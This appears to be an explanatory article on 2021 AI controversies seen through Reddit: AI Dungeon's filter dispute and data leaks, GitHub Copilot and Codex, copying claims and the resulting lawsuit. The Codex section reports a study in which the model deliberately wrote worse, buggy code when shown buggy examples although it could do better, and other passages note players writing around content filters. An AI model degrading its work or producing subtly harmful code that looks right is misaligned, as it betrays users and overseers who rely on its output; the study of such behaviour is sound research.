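# Reddit and AI risk in 2021: AI Dungeon, Copilot, Anthropic and AGI timelines

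## Reddit, GPT-3 and AI Dungeon before April 2021

In 2021, products built on large language models began to reach a wide public. A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting what comes next in a large amount of text. Users of the discussion site Reddit argued over what these products did and where the technology was heading. In April, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, protested against a new content filter. In June, GitHub introduced Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on Codex, a model the company OpenAI had trained on public code. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to research AI safety. On the forum r/singularity, members shared "timelines", forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, would arrive.

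Much of what people argued about in 2021 stemmed from choices that OpenAI and AI Dungeon's makers had made in the previous two years.

### Reddit and its AI forums

Reddit consists of topic forums called subreddits, whose names begin with r/. Users post links or text, comment on posts, and vote posts and comments up or down, which strongly influences what other readers see. The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* reported that the site had 52 million daily visitors and about three million subreddits in 2020. Volunteer moderators run each subreddit with the help of bots. They write its rules and remove posts that break them, while Reddit's employees, called administrators, enforce a content policy for the whole site. In 2020, administrators removed 2 percent of what users added, and moderators removed 4 percent.

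Each subreddit has its own rules and attracts its own users, so there is seldom a single "Reddit view". In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) sorted 33,912 comments about AI from 388 subreddits by topic. Commenters in technology forums such as r/technology mostly discussed technical advances, while those in general forums such as r/Futurology talked more about social effects, including jobs. The comments date from late 2022 and 2023, but there is little reason to think the forums were more alike in 2021.

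Five subreddits matter most for the events of 2021. r/MachineLearning is probably the best known of them among researchers, but the sources contain little about it beyond its grouping with the research and technical forums in *Exploratory Data Analysis*, a student data project. The purpose of r/mlscaling is much clearer because its founder, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes as Gwern, wrote it down. He announced the forum on 30 October 2020, according to GreaterWrong's *Scaling laws*. He started it because he was losing track of all the links, as he wrote in a tweet preserved in his own analytics file (Gwern, 2021). The forum was for research involving very large numbers, such as billions of parameters. In *ML Scaling Subreddit*, Gwern likened such work to high-energy physics, which also needs large investments and consortia. The topics he listed included who would pay for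 it and what the global consequences would be.

r/singularity took its name from the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will at some point transform the world faster than people can follow. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes it as a technology forum that also takes up speculative questions about humanity's future. r/ControlProblem was the forum for AI safety proper. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory page, lists it as the main subreddit on the subject. A user of LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, was cooler in *What are all the AI Alignment and AI Safety Communication*: "not exactly high level discussion", though it passed on a lot of good material from elsewhere. Finally, r/AIDungeon served a single game. Players opened it the day after the game took off in December 2019, and it later became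 the game's official Reddit community.

### GPT-3 and who controlled it

The model behind most of this talk was GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. Like its predecessor GPT-2, it predicted the next piece of text from the text before it, but it was 117 times larger, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its size let a user type a few examples of a task, such as translation or solving anagrams, and have GPT-3 do the next one without further training, an ability GPT-2 had hardly shown.

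OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, holding back the full version for fear that people would use it for spam and fake news. That decision set off an argument on Reddit and Twitter, in which The Gradient's *OpenAI* argued for open release. By November 2019 the full model was out, and anyone with the hardware could run it. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, so customers never had a copy, and sold access through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The customer's program sent a piece of text, and OpenAI's computers generated a continuation and sent it back.

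OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement: it brought in money for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and it let the company respond to misuse, since OpenAI can withdraw access but cannot recall a published model. Reddit was among the first companies to try the API. Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed who its users would be, how risky it was and how open-ended it was. OpenAI would cut off customers whose products served harassment, spam or radicalization, or had "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users". Everything a player typed into a game built on GPT-3 passed through OpenAI's servers, and the game's maker would lose access to the model if it failed to keep players within OpenAI's rules.

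### The scaling hypothesis

People who followed forecasts of AGI cared about GPT-3 more as a data point than as a product. Gwern made the case for this view in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which refers readers to r/mlscaling. Researchers grade a language model by its loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text. As models, data and computing power grew, loss had been falling along a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing cut it by about the same proportion. The trend continued up to GPT-3's size, though many had expected it to flatten sooner, and GPT-3 could pick up tasks from examples, an ability nobody had designed into it. The scaling hypothesis generalizes from these results. It holds that intelligence needs only simple artificial neurons and simple learning rules, on a large enough scale and with varied enough experience, and that bigger networks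 will therefore keep getting more intelligent.

Gwern also suggested how scaling could produce new abilities. A small network can do well on a little data by memorizing the sums it has seen, but the internet contains far too many sums to memorize, so past some point the most compact way to predict them all is to learn arithmetic. He thought models with trillions of parameters were within reach for budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. He left open how lower loss translates into ability, which is the weak step in the argument. The curves show how far loss can still fall, but not what a model will be able to do as a result. He criticized AI researchers' forecasts much more bluntly, writing that they rested on no coherent model of progress and that researchers would say the same soothing things in public whether the scaling hypothesis was true or false. Readers who accepted this had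 a reason to set expert surveys aside and extrapolate for themselves.

### What "AI risk" meant

The phrase covered at least three worries, and people who used it often talked past each other. One was misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. This was OpenAI's stated fear about GPT-2 and the main subject of its rules for the API. After two years of selling access, OpenAI reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most.

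Another worry was unintended harm from existing products, such as biased text, unrequested sexual text, or company staff reading what users thought was private. OpenAI acknowledged in 2020 that its models had biases that would appear in their output.

The third worry was loss of control over future systems. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates two senses of the "control problem", from which r/ControlProblem takes its name. The narrow sense is how people could stay in control of a superintelligent AI. The wider sense is how to make sure that an AI system turns out well by human standards. This is close to what researchers call alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Critics reply that ethics should attend to the smaller problems of existing AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds leading researchers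 using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes keeping "existential risk" mainly for human extinction.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one worry can be useless against another. From the beginning, AI Dungeon players coaxed forbidden text out of the game, and the model also produced such text unasked. Banning the player is at least a relevant response to the first problem, but it punishes the wrong party when the model produces the text unasked.

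### AI Dungeon, 2019 to March 2021

Nick Walton was an undergraduate at Brigham Young University in Utah when he built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*, he had recently taken up Dungeons & Dragons with his brothers and wanted to see whether a machine could be the dungeon master, the player who narrates the world and decides what happens. The small GPT-2 model then available produced mostly nonsense. When OpenAI released the full model that November, Walton fine-tuned it (trained it further) on multiple-choice adventures from the website ChooseYourStory.com. He also replaced the menu of options with a box in which players could type anything.

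The new version went online in December 2019 and had 100,000 players within a week. Every session moved five gigabytes of model data between servers, which cost the university laboratory paying for it $50,000 in three days. Walton took the game down, and fans helped him share the files peer to peer so that people could run it at home. He and his brother Alan then founded a company, Latitude, to run the game as a business. By February 2020 it had a million players.

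AI Dungeon had very little game logic of its own. The software kept no record of characters, places or possessions. It fed the recent exchanges back to the model, along with any facts the player had pinned, and displayed the output. Walton described the consequence in a February 2021 interview for Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. He said that the developer of an ordinary game starts with nothing and programs each possibility, whereas in AI Dungeon everything was possible from the start and the developer had to work out how to add constraints.

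The first constraint that players asked for was on sexual content. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that some players quickly found that the model wrote fluent erotica and valued it for that. Others complained that it brought up sex unbidden, for example when a player wrote that their character was mounting a dragon. Within days of the launch, Walton wrote on the game's subreddit that several players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable", and that the company was working on a filter. From the early months, players also noticed that the model sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and posted warnings online.

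Latitude added a "safe mode", which blocked suggestions containing certain words. It was on by default when Utah Business tried the game, but players could switch it off. People can easily write around such filters, and some players found that safe mode improved the erotica because it pushed the model towards euphemism and analogy. For a while in 2020, the company also tried a filter that changed "rape" to "respect", then dropped it.

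GPT-3 reached AI Dungeon in the summer of 2020, in July according to Wired and in June according to 50 Years of Text Games. Latitude called its version "Dragon". Walton's announcement, *Dragon Model Upgrade*, described several weeks of work with OpenAI and fine-tuning on data from the game. Dragon required a subscription, which was $10 a month according to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020), but a free trial week let people try it without paying while OpenAI was still admitting users to its API by application. The blogger Sotala wrote in *GPT-3 space opera* (2020) that he had found the older game amusing but quickly incoherent. Dragon felt "scary" to him, much more so when he typed in his own random ideas than when he had read other people's transcripts.

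So many people were using AI Dungeon to try out GPT-3 that Walton (2020) warned in August that the first reply to any custom prompt came from GPT-2. This was meant to stop people from using the game as a back door into OpenAI's API. Some of the opinions about GPT-3 circulating at the time may therefore have been based on GPT-2's output.

OpenAI required most of its customers, but not Latitude, to run filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content. The exemption seems inconsistent with OpenAI's own guidance, which singled out open-ended applications as especially prone to misuse, because AI Dungeon was probably among the most open-ended products. Wired gave no reason for the exemption, but a likely reason is that the filters would have spoiled the game. Latitude later wrote in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that the filters ruled out sex and also the fantasy violence common in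 adventure stories. OpenAI was also using AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what GPT-3 could do.

In that February 2021 interview, Walton said that Latitude did not intend to police players' stories, but wanted to let people avoid content they did not want to see. Latitude had already banned some players it caught generating sexual content about children, but players still had reason to think of their unpublished stories as their own business. By then, OpenAI was the company's only supplier of language models.

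### Reddit as evidence

Forum posts are good evidence that something happened to someone, but much weaker evidence of how many people a problem affected or what most users thought of it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) argues that they reveal harms that technical audits tend to miss, such as emotional dependence and loss of trust. AI Dungeon supports this argument, since players were posting about sexual scenes with children more than a year before OpenAI, by its own account, discovered the problem through a new monitoring system.

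A vote takes one click and doesn't record a reason. People vote for jokes, news and things they enjoy being angry about, and TechRadar's *How Reddit turned its millions of users into a content moderation army* notes that popularity doesn't guarantee propriety. Comments come from fewer people than their number suggests. In Qi and colleagues' sample, 249 accounts wrote all 1,227 comments from r/aiwars, a forum for arguments about AI. Their comparison of technology forums with others depends on how the forums are sorted. They counted r/singularity as a technology forum, and it supplied over two-fifths of the comments in that group, but the student project mentioned above put it under society and policy.

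Threads collected years later may also differ from what a forum's members saw, because moderators remove posts and users delete their own. A post removed by a moderator disappears from the subreddit's feed, although The Markup found that anyone who had kept the direct address could often still open it. When users delete their own posts, the images, at least, seem to disappear permanently. In *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, Reagle partly worked around this problem by combining data dumps of early posts with interviews with the subreddits' founders and moderators.

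Press reports preserve some of what was lost, but they are biased toward players with complaints, because those are the people a reporter meets on a forum during a dispute. Wired's main critic of the April filter claimed to have written more than a million words with the game's help, and so was unlikely to be a typical player. Utah Business wrote that many users understood the change and "many more" did not, but gave no count of either group.

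## The AI Dungeon filter and the players' revolt

On 26 April 2021, Latitude switched on a test system to stop AI Dungeon from producing sexual content involving minors, without telling players. Some players writing sexual stories began to get the error message "The AI doesn't know what to say". Utah Business reports that they speculated about censorship and privacy, and soon worked out that the blocked stories involved minors or bestiality.

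Latitude explained itself in a blog post the next day. The test covered any sexual or suggestive content about minors, including fantasy characters who only appeared to be minors. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes a passage in which the company admitted that its silence had caught players and moderators "off guard". Latitude also disclosed that it reviewed the text the system flagged.

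Angry players filled r/AIDungeon with memes mocking the company, announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions and gave the game low ratings in app stores. Its Google Play rating, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6, though a campaign of bad reviews reflects the campaigners' anger more than the average player's opinion. The argument on an unofficial server on the chat service Discord moved so fast that the moderators closed it to get some sleep. Walton answered Vice's questions that week, but three weeks after the announcement Utah Business found that Latitude had done nothing to address the complaints.

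### Who raised the problem

OpenAI and Latitude gave different accounts of how the filter came about. OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system had revealed in April that players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual scenes with children, and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

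According to Latitude's account on AI Dungeon's help site, the company noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and started talks with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to forbid the stories. It let Latitude choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which Latitude thought was too strict for an adventure game. Latitude wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

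Both accounts could be largely true. Latitude was describing published stories, which any visitor could read, while OpenAI was describing text that passed through its API, so each company may have found the problem separately. The accounts conflict over who approached whom, and neither company provided dated messages that would settle the question. OpenAI gave its account within days of the filter's introduction. Latitude gave its account in 2023, when it had changed suppliers and had an interest in looking vigilant. OpenAI also had a reason to say it had acted first, since it had let the game run without the filters it required of most customers. In both accounts, OpenAI made the demand and Latitude had little time to meet it.

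### Why the filter misfired

The best-known false positive (permitted text that a filter wrongly flags) was "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", as TechSpot (2021) gives the sentence. Critics described the filter as a set of regular expressions, which are patterns of characters that a program looks for in text. Such a pattern matches "8-year-old" whether the next word is "girl" or "laptop". The filter may also have looked for a sexual term nearby and found one in "turn on", though that is a guess.

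Reddit user Kagamirin02 told Vice that the filter had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after the word "fuck". In another story, the same user played a mother who could not hug her children goodbye before work. TechSpot found a Reddit screenshot of a flagged question about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy". Players also posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but missed.

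Clumsy patterns were only part of the problem. Any filter for something rare will raise many false alarms, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that players type 10,000 inputs, 1 percent of which break the rule, and that the filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| Illustrative example | Forbidden | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
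| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are correct. Finding all 100 forbidden cases would raise that share to only 17 percent, while cutting the error rate on permitted text from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise it to about 64 percent. In practice, the errors would also fall unevenly. Someone playing a parent would trigger the filter constantly, while players whose stories had no children in them might never trigger it.

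### Private stories and who read them

The second complaint was that Latitude's staff would read private fiction, and the false positives made this worse. Latitude said on Discord that its reviewers would stop reading if a flag looked wrong. If it looked right, they "may look at the user's other stories" for further violations. Walton told Vice that people looked only in the "very few cases" where a story broke the rules. But a reviewer has to read flagged text to find out whether it breaks the rules, and at the rates in the example, 85 percent of those flags would be mistakes.

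Many players used the game for writing they would not have shown to anyone. One man told Vice that he used it to explore sexual fantasies his wife did not share. A Reddit user called CabbieCat had written stories to deal with experiences of child sexual abuse, and valued being able to pause or edit a scene. Such stories were presumably among the most likely to trigger the filter. CabbieCat compared the new policy to "suddenly revealing there was a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

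That same week, players learned that outsiders could have read their stories too. A site reliability engineer using the name AetherDevSecOps had found a security flaw on 18 April and told Latitude the next day. He published his findings on GitHub, and *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), a repost dated 28 April, preserves the text. The game numbered its stories in order, and anyone who sent an upvote request with a story's number could get the full story back, even if its writer had not published it. The engineer could collect about 1,000 stories a minute, and the flaw exposed stories from as far back as December 2019. He had reported the same flaw once before, and Latitude had fixed it, but it had returned, so this time he went public to pressure the company.

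To show how sensitive the material was, he analysed the adventures players had created over four days in April. He kept only what players had typed, dropped copied adventures and counted no more than five per player, which left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million inputs. He then searched them for words from two lists, one of words with only a sexual meaning and one of more ambiguous words. He classed the 31.4 percent of adventures that contained a word from the first list as explicit, and the 46.3 percent that contained a word from either list as not safe for work.

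AetherDevSecOps called these figures lower bounds because his word lists were incomplete. That is fair for the explicit share, but the larger figure could also be too high, because a word list can miscount ambiguous words, just as the filter misread "8-year-old". The method therefore can't support Vice's opening summary that roughly half of the game's content was porn.

Both percentages are shares of adventures, not players, so he was wrong to conclude that "almost half of the userbase" wrote such material. With up to five adventures per player, the 46.3 percent could come from as few as 15 percent of players, if each of them wrote five and everyone else wrote a single harmless one. It could also come from nearly everyone. He did not count stories about children, which would have shown how large the problem behind the filter was. Latitude declined to tell Wired how many adventures contained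 sexual content of any kind.

Gizmodo (2021) reported that Latitude did not tell players about the breach until nearly six months later. The material taken included unpublished stories and the usernames attached to them, but no passwords or email addresses. Latitude conceded in *2021 API Vulnerability* that it had taken too long to tell players. It believed that only the man who reported the flaw had exploited it, and he said he had deleted the data.

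A smaller leak in May did more to confirm the players' fears, because this time someone with authorized access had shared their writing. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, the company learned on 27 May that about 100 excerpts from players' stories had appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan. It traced them to a firm called Taskup. OpenAI was paying a vendor to label text for training systems to recognize sexual content about children, and the vendor had used Taskup. One Taskup contractor had posted the excerpts and claimed to have information that could identify a player.

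Latitude wrote that OpenAI had shared the stories without its knowledge or permission. This is Latitude's account of a partner it had since left, but Latitude also admitted that it had been wrong to delay disclosure, and blamed the delay on bad legal advice and OpenAI's insistence on approving its announcements. Players had been arguing about what Latitude's employees might read. If Latitude's account is right, no promise about its own staff could have protected the players, because OpenAI also received their stories and passed them to contractors that neither the players nor Latitude had heard of.

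### Bans for text the model wrote

Latitude's first filter could ban players automatically. Given the false positives, that would be harsh in any game, but in AI Dungeon the AI also wrote part of the text. An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* claimed that players were automatically banned when the game fed the AI's own text back to it for the next turn. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) argues that Latitude had shifted onto users all responsibility for content they had created together with its model.

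In late May a pseudonymous critic, Aurora, argued in *AuroraPurgatio* that Latitude's own training data was partly to blame. Latitude had fine-tuned its models on a file of 93 hand-picked interactive stories. Walton had deleted the file from the game's public code repository in December 2019, after confirming in a tweet that it was the training data, but the old version was still recoverable. Aurora searched it with regular expressions and found a good deal of sexual and violent material, some of it involving minors. As a check, Aurora typed the names of distinctive characters from the file into the live game. The models wrote those characters into the same sorts of scenes, so the file was still influencing what players saw.

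The names are convincing evidence that the models had learned from the file. They don't establish Aurora's larger claim, that the file was the primary source of the content Latitude was now punishing players for, because GPT-3 had already been trained on far more text before Latitude trained it further. Latitude later accepted the main point, removed the unsafe stories and trained a new model. It then found that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text. The game kept producing unsafe scenes, and some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written.

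### The fear of wider censorship

Some players did not object to the rule itself. A Discord user called Wolfe wrote on the first day that a ban on underage content might be "perfectly acceptable to almost everyone". But Wolfe worried about the "creeping nature" of censorship and feared that Latitude would keep adding to the list of banned content. Latitude promised to continue allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

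The worry turned out to have some basis. By early May, OpenAI had told Wired that Latitude must now use OpenAI's filtering technology, the option Latitude had wanted to avoid. In August, Latitude said those filters went beyond its own content policies. But the cause was different from the one Wolfe had in mind, since Latitude had grown stricter because it depended on a supplier that could change the rules, not by choice.

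### The case for the filter

Much of the anger was about methods, but the filter had a serious purpose. Before April, players could browse more than 70,000 public scenarios, so a published story about child abuse could reach people who hadn't sought it out. The model also generated such scenes unprompted, and Screen Rant (2021) considered the measures necessary for this reason. One Twitter user quoted by TechSpot asked how the filter would protect "any real person". Part of the answer is that a working filter would have spared players these scenes, including some players who had been abused as children.

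Blocking a private story that its writer wants is harder to justify. Some of these stories resembled a diary, as Vice's reporter suggested, except that OpenAI's computers were composing the text. A company can refuse to write sexual scenes about children without first proving that such fiction leads to abuse. That seems a good reason to block the output, but a much weaker reason to ban the player or read through their other stories, because the company has already refused by then.

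Latitude also had practical reasons. It had 20 employees, and if OpenAI had cut it off, every player would have lost the GPT-3 version of the game. Even manual review had a use, since somebody had to check the flags to find out which were wrong. Walton gave this as one of its purposes, but players seldom acknowledged it. Players could have done part of this work by reporting mistakes, but Latitude was only starting to work on a way for them to do so after the revolt had begun.

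### NovelAI and the August settlement

Players who wanted to leave AI Dungeon had few alternatives in April, but that changed quickly. A new project, NovelAI, promised a similar service built on GPT-Neo, an open-source model outside OpenAI's control. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord server grew from nothing to over 6,000 members in a few days, before there was a product to test. That was a lot of interest, since AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day according to OpenAI's website, but joining a chat server is easy and many of those people may have kept playing AI Dungeon. NovelAI opened its beta on 15 June. Other players turned to HoloAI, a similar service, or to KoboldAI, free software that could run on a player's own computer, where no company would see the stories.

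In a mid-August announcement quoted by Techdirt, Latitude said it had reached a settlement with OpenAI. OpenAI's filter would stay, but when an input triggered it, Latitude would send the request to one of its own models instead of stopping the game. That way, OpenAI's models would not write text OpenAI objected to. Latitude warned that its own models would reply more slowly.

The settlement dealt with false positives mostly by making them less harmful to players. In the example above, a filter with the same accuracy would still wrongly flag 495 inputs, but each mistake would now mean a slower reply instead of a possible account ban. Latitude ended manual review of stories in the same month. It also reduced its dependence on OpenAI. A later Latitude roadmap lists a new version of Griffin, one of the game's models, built on the open model GPT-J, along with the return of publishing and search.

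### Latitude's apology and current rules

Latitude also apologized in its 2023 account. It wrote that its filter was "poorly executed", that it had banned some players by mistake and that it had failed to explain what was happening. It agreed that manual moderation had invaded players' privacy. It described some of these events as outside its control but accepted responsibility for its choice of partners. It had also parted ways with employees and consultants whose advice it regretted.

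Latitude's present policy, which it calls the "Walls Approach", limits the model rather than the player. Its *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?* lists one forbidden category, content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the game generates several possible replies to each input, so it can show another if one fails the filter. If none passes, the player gets a message and can try something else. Latitude does not flag, suspend or ban anyone for private single-player stories, and no person reviews the blocked replies. Published work must follow community guidelines.

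These rules address most of the players' objections from 2021. A player now loses one reply to a false positive, and cannot lose an account over a scene the model invented. According to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, staff read players' inputs only with permission, for example when someone asks for support.

Players still have to trust companies other than Latitude. The game encrypts stored stories but must decrypt parts of them for the model to continue the plot. It also sends the model's replies to an outside firm, Hive, which scores them against the player's chosen safety level. Latitude promises in *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* that Hive deletes the text immediately and does not train on it.

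## GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex: copying, jobs and safety

AI Dungeon's players objected to companies reading stories they had meant to keep private. Two months later, Copilot, another product built on OpenAI's models, drew complaints from programmers who disliked how a company had used their published work. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, released a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021, according to *Study of software developers' experience using the Github Copilot Tool* (2023). Copilot worked inside a programmer's editor, where it used the existing code and comments to suggest a continuation in grey text, which could be the rest of a line or a whole function. The programmer could accept, edit or ignore the suggestion. More than 1.2 million developers took part in the preview before the general release in June 2022, according to *It would work for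 me too* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

Copilot's suggestions came from Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. In July, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) described early versions of Codex. In August, OpenAI opened a private test of Codex through its API, so that other companies could build on it as Latitude had built on GPT-3.

### What Codex could do

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on 159 gigabytes of filtered Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects. The researchers were surprised that starting from a model already trained on English text did not improve the final results, though it made training faster.

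Most earlier tests of code-writing models compared the output with a reference answer, which penalizes a correct program written in a different way. Chen and colleagues ran the code instead. They wrote a set of 164 small problems, called HumanEval, by hand because Codex might already have seen the answers to problems taken from the web. Each problem gives a function's name and inputs and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts as correct if it passes every test for that problem. The largest Codex model succeeded 90 percent of the time at adding one to every number in a list, but only 0.5 percent of the time at undoing a simple scrambling of letters.

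A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can fail at a problem once and solve it on the next try. The paper therefore reports pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For each problem, the researchers generated n answers (200 in their case), counted the c answers that passed, and calculated:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain only wrong ones, and a model's score is the average over all the problems. If 3 answers out of 10 are correct, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30 percent, for one attempt. For five attempts, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only wrong answers, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent. A simpler estimate, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives about 83 percent. The paper shows that this estimate is biased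 and that the formula is right on average.

| Model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | 37.7% | 77.5% |

Codex-S had extra training on correct, self-contained functions. GPT-3 solved none of the problems. The paper's abstract gives 70.2 percent where its table gives 72.3 percent.

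The scores for 100 attempts are a poor guide to what Copilot's users saw, because somebody has to find the working answer among the hundred, and a programmer waiting for a suggestion seldom has tests ready to identify it. When the researchers kept only the answer to which Codex-S assigned the highest probability, it solved 44.5 percent of the problems. Codex was also bad at combining steps. The researchers chained together simple operations, such as making text lowercase and removing every third character, and each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. They expected a strong student who had just finished an introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex did.

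People who followed the scaling hypothesis were probably more interested in the trend than in the scores. Codex's loss on unseen code fell along a power law, by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in model size, which believers in the hypothesis could take as another reason to expect AGI early. The scores were soon surpassed. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) lists a 33-billion-parameter model that solved 79.9 percent of HumanEval in one attempt.

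### Bugs in, bugs out

The paper also included an experiment on alignment. Codex had learned to continue code as the programmers on GitHub would, and many of them write bad code, so a model trained this way might add more bugs to a buggy file even though it could do better.

To test this, Chen and colleagues took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a subtly wrong solution to each, with mistakes such as counting one step too far. They then gave Codex a new problem preceded by three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. It wrote worse code after the buggy ones. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The gap was wider in larger models.

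The researchers called this misalignment rather than incompetence. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it can produce what the user wants, and can distinguish that from what the user doesn't want, but produces something else. Codex's results with the correct examples showed that it could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the researchers assumed that a little training would teach it to recognize the instruction.

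Another possible explanation is that strange prompts simply make the model perform worse. The researchers thought this unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub has plenty of code with the same kinds of mistakes. That is a fair reply for a single bug, but three wrong solutions in a row, each under a clear description of the task, must be much rarer.

They did not expect this behavior to do much harm in 2021, but it worried them because they thought it "likely to become worse, not better" as models improved. A much more capable model, trained to win users' approval, might write harmful code that looked right even on careful inspection. The paper backed this worry about controlling future systems with a small experiment. Four of its authors had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared.

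The paper expressed less concern about misuse. Codex gave little help with writing malware and was worse than simple existing tools at finding security flaws. The team also monitored online forums for signs that criminals were using language models to write code, and found enthusiasm for automating programming but no mention of malware. Ordinary use was a more immediate problem, because Codex often used clearly insecure settings when the researchers asked it for encryption keys, and larger models were not reliably better.

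### The copying dispute

Much of the code on GitHub is open source, so others may use and change it on certain conditions. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code to release that program under the GPL. Copilot's suggestions came without copyright notices, so a programmer who accepted one could not tell whose code it resembled or what conditions applied. Some authors objected to any training on their code, while others objected only if Copilot produced a recognizable copy.

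OpenAI defended its training as fair use, the exception in US copyright law for some unlicensed uses. Chen and colleagues wrote that training on public data such as GitHub's had "previously been identified" as fair use. They cited OpenAI's own 2019 submission to the US patent office, which shows what the company believed but does not independently support the claim.

On copying, they cited a study by GitHub's Albert Ziegler that found fewer than 0.1 percent of suggestions matched code in the training data. They added that the matches were common expressions that programmers had used repeatedly.

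On 2 July, days after the launch, the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a famous counterexample on Twitter. His recording showed Copilot writing out a well-known function from the 1999 video game Quake III Arena, including the original programmers' swearing in the comments. The function is a shortcut for calculating one divided by a square root. The game's developer had released it under the GPL, but Copilot went on to suggest the wrong licence.

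Ziegler's figure and Ronacher's recording are compatible. Programmers had pasted the Quake function into a great many projects, so it appeared many times in Codex's training data, and the paper said matches occur with code repeated in this way. But the paper treated repeated snippets as mere convention, whereas the Quake function was distinctive work that people had liked enough to copy. A low rate can also produce a lot of copying. If each of the 1.2 million preview users had received just ten suggestions, 0.1 percent would have been 12,000 copies.

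### The lawsuit

In November 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of their claims, including one for fraud, in May 2023. After further proceedings, two claims for breach of contract remained, along with one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright information, such as an author's name or licence terms, from a work. Tigar dismissed the DMCA claim as well, and the programmers appealed.

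The programmers lost on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that Copilot had created new works that never contained the copyright information, even if their code was the same, so it had removed nothing. The programmers also argued that the companies had stripped out the information when preparing the training data, but the court refused to consider this because they had not properly raised it in their complaint.

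Open-source advocates disagreed about the result. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called it a big win for programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). Others stressed how narrow it was. Duane O'Brien, head of the Open Source Initiative, pointed out that the claim about breached licences is still before the lower court, as quoted by Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (the headline wrongly credits a district court). Karen Sandler of the Software Freedom Conservancy noted that the opinion leaves open whether generated code can infringe copyright. The appeals court did not decide whether training on GPL code is fair use, because the complaint was not about training.

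### What Reddit users wrote about Copilot

*Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of Reddit's side of this argument. The researchers collected 8,349 Copilot-related comments from five subreddits, including r/programming and r/opensource, and kept 193 about security, privacy or trust. They added 190 more, filtered in the same way, from Hacker News, a technology discussion site, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

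Reddit users wrote half of the final sample but about two-thirds of the comments on licensing. One argued that Copilot "violates most licenses", because even the MIT licence requires attribution. Another asked whether Copilot might save a company's confidential code and show it to other people.

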